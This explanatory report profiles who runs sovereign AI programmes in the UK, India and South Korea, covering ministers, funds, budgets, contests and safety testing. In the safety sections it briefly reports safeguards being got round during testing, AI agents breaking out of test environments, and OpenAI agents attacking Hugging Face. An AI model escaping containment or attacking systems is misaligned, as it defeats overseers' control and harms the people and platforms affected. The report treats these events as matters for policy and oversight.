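# Who Runs National Sovereign AI Programmes: Leaders, Budgets and Positions on Safety

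## How to find out who runs a sovereign AI programme

Sovereign AI means artificial intelligence models, computers or companies that a state supports in order to depend less on foreign suppliers. The support may be a grant, a purchase order, a shareholding or free time on a public supercomputer, and one programme can combine several of these. Responsibility is also divided, so one person is rarely in charge of everything. A politician answers for the programme, an appointee runs it, an agency funds it and a company or university builds the models.

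A few technical terms recur in the budgets. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many uses, from tutoring to summarising medical notes. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. If the developer publishes those numbers for download, the model is open-weight. Anyone with suitable machines can then run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Governments usually allocate it in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit) used for one hour, so a thousand chips running continuously for 30 days supply 720,000 GPU hours. A new chip can do as much work in an hour as an old one does in several.

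### What "sovereign" can mean

The word "sovereign" causes more trouble than the technical terms. *Tech sovereignty*, a news briefing from the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it strictly, requiring a single jurisdiction to house, operate and govern the whole infrastructure. British ministers use the word more loosely. Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, told MPs that sovereign capability was about having what the UK needs to lead the world in AI, a remark quoted in a March 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Her definition gives an outsider nothing to check. In June a minister told the House of Lords that sovereignty meant leverage, that is, owning technologies other countries cannot do without (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

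James Wise, the venture capitalist who chairs the UK government's Sovereign AI unit, has a more usable scheme with three levels, summarised in the notes to Anglofuturism's podcast interview *James Wise*. The lowest level is resilience, which means no one can switch off the country's chips overnight. Wise thinks this requires three or four suppliers, but not exclusively British chips. The next level is economic sovereignty, where the country and its ordinary citizens share the gains. On this test, Wise does not see Google's ownership of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, as a simple loss, because Britain kept the team and the income taxes and received billions in investment from Google's parent company. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, called DeepMind's sale one of the things to regret most. The highest level is the full-stack version, with the whole system under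 national law and control.

Wise thinks complete self-sufficiency is out of reach for physical reasons. Producing a single token, the fragment of text a language model generates at each step, depends on about 35 countries. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and well-funded rivals are still trying to copy them. The quartz used in chipmaking comes from one mine in North Carolina. Even Arm, the British chip designer, cannot make a chip alone. Wise therefore sets a modest test: "having enough power to mean no one can turn you off."

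Kendall also told MPs, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), that no one country could control the whole supply chain. The argument seems sound, but it leaves open how much control is enough. Counting suppliers can mislead, because four suppliers under one foreign government are close to one supplier for this purpose. Having the machines on home soil does not guarantee control either. Researchers cited in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) estimated that the UK hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only around 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies own most of the rest and operate it through remote management software. If they or their governments restricted access, servers in Britain could become unusable.

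### Nvidia's part in the idea

The best-known promoter of sovereign AI is Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, who has pitched it to governments since at least 2023. At London Tech Week in June 2025, Huang praised Britain's AI researchers but complained that the country had no AI infrastructure of its own. Nvidia clearly stood to gain, because any infrastructure Britain built would consist largely of its chips, and national governments were the next customers with large budgets after the big cloud companies and model developers. That does not make Huang wrong, but a country that follows the advice may just end up relying on American chips instead of American cloud companies.

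Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, traces governments' worries about AI to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT widely and with little warning. The Tony Blair Institute estimates that the United States and China account for more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. In response, the UK and India have spread money over many companies, South Korea holds a contest among developers, and Gulf states work through state companies. Digital Watch's *Sovereign AI becomes a strategic question for governments* describes how some countries adapt foreign models to local languages and rules instead of training their own.

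The case against the more ambitious sovereign AI programmes is serious. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) says government spending on the full range of hardware and capabilities is on track to pass $1 trillion by 2030, and compares this to a cook forging the pans before making dinner. On this view, a country does better to buy the best components and learn to use them well. That advice depends on sellers continuing to sell, and one of them abruptly stopped in June 2026.

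### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government sent the AI company Anthropic an export control directive covering its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

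The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of approved organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the interval ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*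 (2026).

British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026), their report on science and foreign policy, on 7 July. They used the American order as evidence against the government's idea of sovereignty as leverage, and Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* sets out their argument. Leverage works if a partner hesitates before cutting a country off, but this order made no exception for allies. Two days later Onwurah told the Commons that the order had been a watershed and had proved "that there is actually a kill switch", according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

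The committee wanted ministers to define technological sovereignty, identify the country's main dependencies and use the answers to guide investment and procurement. Keir Starmer, then the outgoing prime minister, had refused to publish a list of technologies in need of British investment. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) quotes him as saying that this would mean "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors". The MPs replied that China and Russia probably already knew about these vulnerabilities but British companies did not, and that ministers could share anything sensitive in confidence with Parliament's intelligence committee.

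The episode showed that a foreign government could end access within hours. It was short, though, and it also affected American users, and nothing in it suggests hostility towards Britain in particular. We can accept that this kill switch exists without accepting every proposed remedy. A national model is one protection. Downloaded open-weight models and contracts with suppliers in several countries are others, and they cost less, though the available models may be weaker.

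### Five names to find

With that background, a reader can take any country's programme and look for five people or bodies, in this order.

1. The responsible minister is the politician who answers for the programme and can change its aims. The government's list of ministers is the place to start, followed by parliamentary answers. The person who replies to a question may only be speaking for a colleague: Chris Elmore answered for the Foreign Office when an MP asked about Anthropic in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026).

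2. The programme head is the official or appointee who runs it from day to day. Newspapers tend to quote whoever gives interviews, and that may be a part-time chair. The appointment notice should give the actual duties, the length of the term and the person to whom the head reports.

3. The body that releases the money is often neither of these. In Britain ministers set a budget and priorities, and the funding agency UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) decides who receives research grants. When Kendall and the department's top civil servant explained this division during a dispute over physics funding, Onwurah replied that the committee was "very confused as to who is accountable and responsible". A reader who has trouble here is in good company.

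4. The developer is the company, university or consortium that trains the model. UKRI's £60 million for British AI models, for instance, was to go to two university consortia. Where a state company does the work, as in parts of the Gulf, one executive may be both developer and programme head.

5. The tester is whoever checks the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Several countries have a safety institute for this, a public body that Britain calls the AI Security Institute (AISI). It is worth asking whether the institute tests the programme's own models at all. Elmore's answer, dated 3 December 2026, was that AISI continues to test "the world's most capable models" before deployment, and a modest national model may not be among them.

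Each name needs a date. Kendall gave evidence as technology secretary on 8 July 2026. By 4 September, after a change of prime minister, Onwurah was writing to Kanishka Narayan, who had a new post as Minister for AI, and the departments had changed as well. A profile from spring 2026 could therefore name the wrong minister and ministry. For each person, we would want the date of appointment, the date of the latest official page that gives them the title, and any other job they hold. In that letter to Narayan, Onwurah also asked how Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a senior role at Anthropic.

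### Money spent, committed and announced

Budget figures for these programmes mix three kinds of money. Money spent has left the public account, and the evidence for it is a set of accounts, a signed contract, a grant record or a shareholding. Money committed is a sum that a government has set aside or promised. Announced private investment is money that a company says it intends to spend. A minister may repeat the figure but cannot compel the company to spend it.

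Britain's headline figure of £1.6 billion is a commitment, which the Lords minister broke down into £500 million for the sovereign AI fund and £1.1 billion for an AI hardware plan. The hardware plan includes "up to" £400 million for buying new chips, so the actual amount could be much less. Later in the year, SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* described a £1.1 billion "AI sovereignty plan", with £750 million of it for a national supercomputer and domestic chip capabilities. The two £1.1 billion figures may describe the same money, so a reader would need to check before adding them.

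Announcements of private investment deserve the most caution. Onwurah told Kendall in July that some data centres had not received the investment promised and had struggled to connect to the electricity grid. Kendall was confident that the money would come. A reader can settle such a disagreement by looking for planning consents, grid connections and installed chips. Free compute complicates the accounts further, because a company may receive GPU hours and no cash, so a reader needs to know how many hours it used and on which chips.

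### Three grades of evidence on safety

A leader's statements are the weakest evidence. They show what the person is prepared to defend in public and perhaps what that person will prioritise. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that George Williamson, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, doubts the percentages that some in the industry put on human extinction. This is useful to know about someone who may build national models, but a leader's views, whether sceptical or alarmed, don't show how any model behaves.

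A rule or test inside the programme is better evidence. It shows that somebody has a duty to check, and sometimes that the organisation accepts a disadvantage to do so. Anthropic, for example, keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days to catch misuse, although it admits that this hurts it with customers. An internal rule doesn't show that it works, since the people who wrote it also judge the results and can usually waive it. The things to look for are the published text, the name of whoever can grant exceptions, and at least one occasion when the rule delayed or changed something.

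Testing by a separate body is the strongest grade, because the tester has less reason to want a pass. It still has limits, and the Fable case shows most of them. AISI tested both models before release. A peer told the Lords that the institute had found ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across the board. Both can be true, so besides knowing that AISI tested a model, we need to know what the testers looked for, what they found and what the developer did next.

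A tester also needs access and some power to act. The peer wanted AISI to have legal authority to delay a launch, but the minister pointed to existing sector regulators. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the separate Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers over model access, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop.

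Secrecy is a further problem. METR, an outside evaluator, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic removed commercially sensitive passages from the report. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to MPs, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. For a state programme, it also matters whether the minister who wants the national model to succeed controls the tester's budget.

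## Funding many companies: the UK and India

The UK and India both spread public support over many companies. The UK mostly buys shares in start-ups and gives them supercomputer time, while India mostly subsidises the hire of privately owned chips, with extra help for 12 teams building models. Neither country loses everything if one company fails, but most companies get a modest share, and it takes some work to find out who is responsible for each programme as a whole.

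### Who runs the British programme

Kanishka Narayan is the responsible minister. He became Minister for Artificial Intelligence on 20 July 2026 and holds the post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), according to his UK government biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. Before that, he was a junior minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that week.

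Burnham moved AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute (AISI) to the Cabinet Office, and moved science and support for innovative firms to BIST. The UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, does not mention the Sovereign AI fund, and later evidence about which department runs it is mixed. The Cabinet Office announces the fund's deals, but BIST handled an information request about its managing partner, and Narayan's BIST brief includes the public AI supercomputers. Narayan is a minister in both departments, so he is the minister to ask whichever one runs the fund.

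Narayan also leads a new AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Vallance reports directly to the prime minister, and the taskforce reports to Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo. Vallance and the taskforce are responsible for the government's whole AI strategy, and Vallance does not head the fund.

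James Wise chairs the Sovereign AI unit. Suzanne Ashman, formerly of the venture capital firms LocalGlobe and Latitude, is its managing partner and the nearest thing to a programme head. Sovereign AI (2026) announced in August that she would lead the £500 million fund, working with Joséphine Kant and the unit's investment team. *The UK Launches Its $675 Million Sovereign AI Fund*, a report on the April launch, predates that announcement and names only Wise and Kant as leaders. It says Kant previously worked at Dogwood Ventures and the American start-up accelerator Y Combinator.

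The industry bodies TechUK and Startup Coalition warned in July that splitting up DSIT's work would slow the fund, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders*. The fund announced at least three investments in November, so it has not stalled, although talks on those deals may have begun before the split.

### What a company gets

The UK government launched the fund in April 2026 and describes the package in *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. The fund buys shares, so taxpayers bear losses and keep a portion of any gains. The usual investment is £1 million to £10 million, according to the fund's website, Sovereign AI. A start-up can also receive up to a million free GPU hours. Companies that receive investment get visa decisions within a working day, and their first ten visas are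 free. A further £282 million offer for research and development opened with a call for new datasets.

The first investment went to Callosum, whose software makes different kinds of chip work together. Six other companies received free supercomputer time: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. Their work ranges from brain disease to coding agents for defence. The fund also secured a right of first refusal on future investment in some of them, which gives the public a chance to profit from the compute it provided.

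November's deals were just as varied. The fund backed Potential Sciences, which uses AI to design medicines (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*, 2026). It then invested in the chip designer Fractile alongside the state-owned British Business Bank (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). The third company was Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems. Agon raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million, but the government did not disclose its own contribution (Wraight, *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*, 2026). Without that figure, outsiders cannot work out how much of the £500 million has been spent.

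Sovereign AI also runs a £180 million procurement scheme, in which the government pays companies to develop something it needs and lets them keep the intellectual property. On 2 December, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two contracts, which together come to less than 3% of the scheme. Arondite gets £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap AI models without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword gets £2 million over 18 months to give government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of output.

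Doubleword's contract is small, but it gives the government one of the cheaper protections against another order like the American one in June.

We would not add these headline sums together. There is also a £100 million competition for AI in public services, which may overlap with the procurement scheme or the £282 million offer. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* calls it the latest part of Sovereign AI's support.

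### Public supercomputers and what a million GPU hours buys

The free compute comes from the AI Research Resource, a national pool of AI supercomputers. The government delivers it with UKRI and suppliers including Nvidia and HPE, according to Government Technology's *Compute roadmap to boost AI*. The pool's most powerful machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, run by the University of Bristol's supercomputing centre, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing. Simon McIntosh-Smith was the centre's director when the full machine opened in July 2025.

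The largest grant a start-up can get is a million GPU hours, equivalent to about 114 chips running day and night for a year. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, so the grant equals roughly 7.6 days on the whole machine. That is a lot of computing for a young company, but little compared with what the leading AI laboratories use.

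Isambard-AI can supply at most about 48 million GPU hours a year, and academics need some of them. Within three months of launch, start-ups had submitted over 200 applications for more than 67 million hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Meeting every request would take the entire machine about 1.4 years. In June, the government responded by doubling the share of the national pool for companies in the fund, which presumably leaves less for everyone else until new machines open.

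The UK plans two new supercomputers, each costing £750 million. The first, a national AI supercomputer due in 2030, is part of the £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan of June 2026. It will join the AI Research Resource and combine several kinds of chip. The second, the Next National Supercomputing Service at the University of Edinburgh, will replace the existing ARCHER2 machine and specialise in high-precision simulation, such as climate modelling. It is additional to the hardware plan, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

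Of the £400 million for the AI machine's chips, £150 million is an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets an agreed specification. The government hopes British chip designers will win some of that business. It now owns shares in one of them, Fractile, so the officials who choose the chips will need to ignore how their choice affects the state's investment.

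### Objections to the fund and its leaders

Some critics think the fund's £500 million is far too little to matter, and others think the state should stay out. Wise considers both complaints partly fair, according to the notes to his Anglofuturism interview. On size, he points out that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round, about a hundred times the British fund, and that no institution in Britain could have provided that much. He blames a wider shortage of capital, and in particular a fee cap that has driven British pension funds away from investing in young companies.

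The fund is too small to finance a British rival to Anthropic, but a few million pounds and a week of Isambard-AI could still make a real difference to a new chip designer or drug-discovery company. The government's science advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, want something more ambitious. In October they called for an AI sovereignty plan and warned that without one Britain might become merely a high-value customer (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

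Wise replies to those who want the state to stay out that taxpayers share in the gains as well as the losses. This is a good argument for buying shares instead of giving grants, but it does not establish that the companies needed public money. A firm that can raise $70 million, as Agon did, may have had other offers.

The more awkward complaints concern conflicts of interest. Williamson (2026) reported in *Revealed* on 4 December that Ashman stands to profit from three start-ups in the fund's portfolio. The story relies on papers that BIST mistakenly attached to a freedom of information reply. They show that Ashman has carried interest, a share of a fund's profits, in 17 investment vehicles belonging to her former employers. Williamson matched three of these vehicles to holdings in two of the start-ups, the AI companies CuspAI and Olix. Ashman has a direct personal investment in the third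 start-up.

Sovereign AI had published its defence in August, in *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026). Ashman is Tony Blair's daughter-in-law, but she won a five-stage competition with over 60 candidates in which ministers took no part. She stays out of decisions that involve her interests, under arrangements agreed with the department's top civil servant. We have seen no evidence that she influenced a decision in which she had a stake. But the August statement named none of the companies involved, so the public could not check it.

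Wise raises a similar difficulty, because he remains a partner at Balderton Capital, which invests in technology start-ups. He could be chairing the fund while it considers one of Balderton's companies or a competitor of one. The usual reply is that people who can judge start-ups mostly come from firms that invest in them, and that they can withdraw from particular decisions. That seems reasonable to us if somebody publishes a list of who withdrew from each deal, which would largely answer the objection to both Wise and Ashman.

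### What British leaders say about safety, and who tests

Wise complains that the people building AI models are "obsessed with the dystopian" and bad at describing a good future. When his interviewers asked what would happen if machines took over all mental and manual work, he called this an extremist argument and replied that a tractor once did the work of fifty men. The comparison is weak because farm workers could move to jobs that tractors couldn't do, while the question assumed that no jobs were left to move to. Still, he told the interviewers that he was more worried than most people in government.

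Narayan has said more about the danger of losing control of AI. In February an MP asked him what mechanisms coordinated the government's preparations for it. In his answer of 5 March, available from Westminster Brief, he accepted that many experts take the possibility seriously. He described AISI's research into whether models could evade human control, and the Alignment Project, which is distributing up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. He did not name any mechanism for coordinating preparations across government.

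Narayan's tone hardened in the autumn, after AI agents had broken out of test environments. He told Fortune that the risks had grown and that testing was not enough (Stan, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, 2026). In a letter to a committee chair, he called the safety and security of the British people the "overriding priority" and kept "the full range of potential interventions" open (Narayan, 2026). A week later he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and asked for a middle ground (Politics Home, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). These positions are compatible, but they leave it unclear what he would require of a developer.

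Dame Chi Onwurah had asked him roughly that on 4 September, after OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed gaps relevant to both questions: voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act if AISI's assessment differs from the company's.

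AISI's move to the Cabinet Office has brought it closer to power. On 29 November it wrote to Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham read part of the letter aloud to MPs the next day (Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The drawback is that Narayan, who promotes British AI companies, is also a minister in the department responsible for AISI. That matters little while AISI concentrates on American models, but it would matter a good deal if AISI had to give a bad report on a company the fund owned.

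The fund lists trust, safety and assurance among its five priority sectors, so it may invest in companies that test AI. That is different from requiring every company it backs to be tested.

### India's mission and its developers

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore (about Rs 104 billion, or $1.25 billion at the time) over five years. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Minister of Electronics and Information Technology, is responsible for it. The original plan put 44% of the money into compute.

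The mission offers about 38,000 GPUs to start-ups, researchers and public bodies. Private cloud companies own the chips and the government pays part of the rent, which has brought the average price down to about Rs 65 per GPU hour. At that rate, a million GPU hours would cost the user Rs 6.5 crore. A British start-up granted the same number of hours would pay nothing, but India has far more chips to allocate.

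The ministry also chose 12 teams to build foundation models, and four of them show the range.

| Team | Founders or leader | Task or main releases |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar | Language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, unveiled in February 2026 |
| Soket | Abhishek Upperwal | Task: a model with 120 billion parameters. Its small Pragna-1B model came out in 2024, before the award |
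| Gnani | Ganesh Gopalan and Ananth Nagaraj | Speech recognition and speech generation models for Indian languages, under the name Vachana |
| BharatGen | Ganesh Ramakrishnan of IIT Bombay, leading a group of universities | The Param series of models for Indian languages |

India has spread its support unevenly among its 12 recipients. Sarvam was awarded the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, or about 18 million GPU hours, which is 18 times the most a British start-up can receive on chips of the same generation. India's programme is therefore a partial exception to the pattern of many small awards, and somewhat closer to South Korea's.

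### A change of head in Delhi

Abhishek Singh ran the mission until the spring of 2026, when an order of 31 March moved him to the National Testing Agency, which runs national examinations. The government named no successor at the time, according to Business Today (2026). The transfer came a month after the mission's international AI summit, which was criticised for poor logistics and security lapses. The order also covered several other senior officials, and Business Today does not present the transfer as a punishment.

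Saurabh Vijay took over in June, after the post had been vacant for about two months. He also runs the Unique Identification Authority of India, which issues Aadhaar identity numbers. Sudeep Shrivastava, the chief operating officer, is therefore likely to have a larger role in daily business than the title suggests.

The criticism of the vacancy is fair, since 12 teams were working without a permanent head to settle disputes or defend the budget, though the chip contracts and model awards were already in place. Holding two posts is not new either, since Singh also ran the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency. We are more concerned about the double post than the vacancy, because the vacancy is over but Vijay will still have to divide time between this job and the identity authority.

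### How India handles safety

Vaishnaw favours what he calls a techno-legal approach, which means building technical tools such as deepfake detectors and relying less on new laws. His ministry took a stricter line in March 2024, when it issued an advisory telling platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after companies objected.

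In January 2025 Vaishnaw announced an AI Safety Institute that would work through a network of universities and other partners. National guidelines followed in November 2025 and gave the institute a part in testing and research. The guidelines were voluntary and did not require Sarvam or any other team to pass an outside test before releasing a model. This is a significant gap for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall. Safe and trusted AI received about Rs 20 crore, or 0.2%, of the original budget, which gives some idea of the priorities.

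## Choosing a few national developers: South Korea and Japan

Training a large foundation model takes thousands of chips working together for months, so a government that wants one has to decide who gets the chips. The UK largely avoids that decision by giving a little help to many start-ups, and India has only partly made it. South Korea decides through a knockout contest. Japan is backing a single large developer, Noetra, while still funding many smaller projects.

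### Who is responsible in South Korea

Bae Kyung-hoon, deputy prime minister and Minister of Science and ICT, is the responsible minister and answers to President Lee Jae-myung. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, runs the contest in practice, announcing the results and defending the rules. Choi Dong-won, the ministry's director for AI infrastructure policy, discusses the marking scheme with the teams.

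Lee Hae-min, until then a member of parliament, became the president's senior secretary for AI and future planning on 30 August 2026. Ha Jung-woo, the first to hold the post, had left to stand in a parliamentary by-election in Busan and lost. Ha became vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee on the same day that Lee Hae-min took over. The president's office coordinates the ministries, the committee plans for the longer term and Bae's ministry carries out the policy, according to 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*. Lee Hae-min's office also covers science, population and climate, so Bae and Ryu remain the people to ask about the contest.

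Bae ran LG AI Research before joining the government in 2025, and Ha came from Naver's cloud business, so both men had a former employer in the contest. The results don't look like favouritism, since the ministry disqualified Naver's team in January and LG's team fell from first place to third by August. Those ties are still a good reason to publish the full marks.

Lim Woo-hyung and Lee Hong-lak jointly head LG AI Research. Kim Tae-yoon led SK Telecom's model work when the contest began, co-founder Sung Kim took Upstage into the contest, and Lim Jung-hwan was Motif's chief executive when Motif joined. The information on the last three people dates from their teams' entry, so they may no longer hold those jobs.

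### Five teams and a rule about borrowed parts

South Korea's contest began in June 2025 and aimed for models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI each led a consortium. The ministry lends the teams chips, evaluates their models at each stage and drops teams until two are left.

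South Korea had planned to keep four teams after the first round in January 2026 but kept only three. LG came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated, and the ministry found against Naver on originality.

Naver's model used ready-made open-source encoders, the components that convert images and sound into numbers a language model can process. Ryu accepted that the licences were in order. He objected that Naver had kept the encoders' existing weights (parameters) instead of wiping them and retraining on its own data, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). Naver replied that it had an encoder of its own and that the borrowed parts were a minor share of the system. The ministry did not consider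 this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had started.

It is debatable whether the rule makes South Korea more independent, because no foreign government can switch off a component that a Korean company has already downloaded. The better argument for the rule is that a company that has trained every part of its model has the skill to replace any part later. Naver chose not to re-enter, and a start-up, Motif Technologies, won the vacant place.

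### The August scores

The second round based 40 points on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), 35 on a panel of ten outside experts and 25 on users. The marks below come from *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026). We calculated the last column.

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) | Total without users (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 | 51.5 |
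| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 | 51.8 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 50.1 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 | 51.7 |

Motif was eliminated. Without the user marks, it would have come second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, and LG would have come last. The four totals without user marks span only 1.7 points, so the users did not overrule a clear technical verdict. Ryu said on the day that it was hard to call any one category decisive, but the published marks suggest that the user category was.

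The user marks came from 49 professional users (up to 15 points) and 185 members of the public (up to 10). Ryu said that the public's vote had not changed which team was eliminated, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. He was right on this narrower point. The averages and top marks show that Motif still finishes last without the public's marks, as it lost more ground with the professionals than with the public.

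Motif has limited grounds to complain about the rules, because the ministry discussed them with the teams and none objected to the final version. A state that wants people to use its models can also reasonably ask users what they think. But we doubt that a panel of 49 people, mostly or entirely from AI start-ups, was big enough to have such a large say in which company kept about 1,000 chips.

On 18 August the ministry named only the three surviving teams. Two days later it gave the top mark in each category, and on 27 August it released the full marks, after Motif asked for this and the other teams agreed. It had withheld them because it believed publicity after January's round had exaggerated the leaders' advantage and risked stigmatising the other teams, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*. That is a fair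 concern, but the contest is publicly funded, and without the full marks outsiders could not have seen how much the user vote mattered.

### How far the teams are from the target

Part of the benchmark score came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, general ability and agent tasks. Motif's model scored 47 in mid-August, the highest score from outside the United States and China. The leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus, scored 63, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026).

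Motif therefore reached about 75% of the leading score. Meeting the 95% target would have required about 60 points, although Money Today puts the threshold at 57. A ratio of index points is only a rough measure of ability, but Motif fell well short of either figure, and the three remaining teams scored lower still. Some observers suspected that teams had tuned their models to the test. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this, and it found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

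Ryu said in August that the gap with the world's best models had narrowed since the first round. At the same briefing, the ministry said it might restructure the project because the gap was so wide. Both statements may be accurate, but the second has had more effect on policy.

### The frontier programme

The ministry now plans a separate programme to build a frontier model, meaning one close to the best in the world. It would start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. By comparison, six months of chips for the three remaining teams cost about 120 billion won.

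Most of the new money would go on hardware. The September budget proposal included 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. These add up to 4.65 trillion won, which is probably the source of the headline figure.

Ryu makes the case for the programme in 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. The companies and experts the ministry consulted agreed that sharing out more chips among competing teams would not close the gap. Ryu considers it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, and aims to come close to the best Chinese models. The state would buy shares instead of giving a grant, so the state-owned Korea Development Bank would review the finances first. Ryu wants private investors to match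 the public money. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member of parliament, put the private share at 11 trillion won. That figure is still an ambition, because the ministry has not yet chosen a company to receive the investment.

Park also asked whether the programme would favour particular companies. Bae told parliament on 23 October that the ministry had first planned to give the work to the contest's two winners. Each would have received more than 10,000 chips, ten times the present number, and he thought this would invite accusations of favouritism. The ministry therefore switched to an open call, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. Bae denied that the president had ordered the programme. When Park asked for the original budget draft, Bae said members could read it but the finance authorities opposed handing it over.

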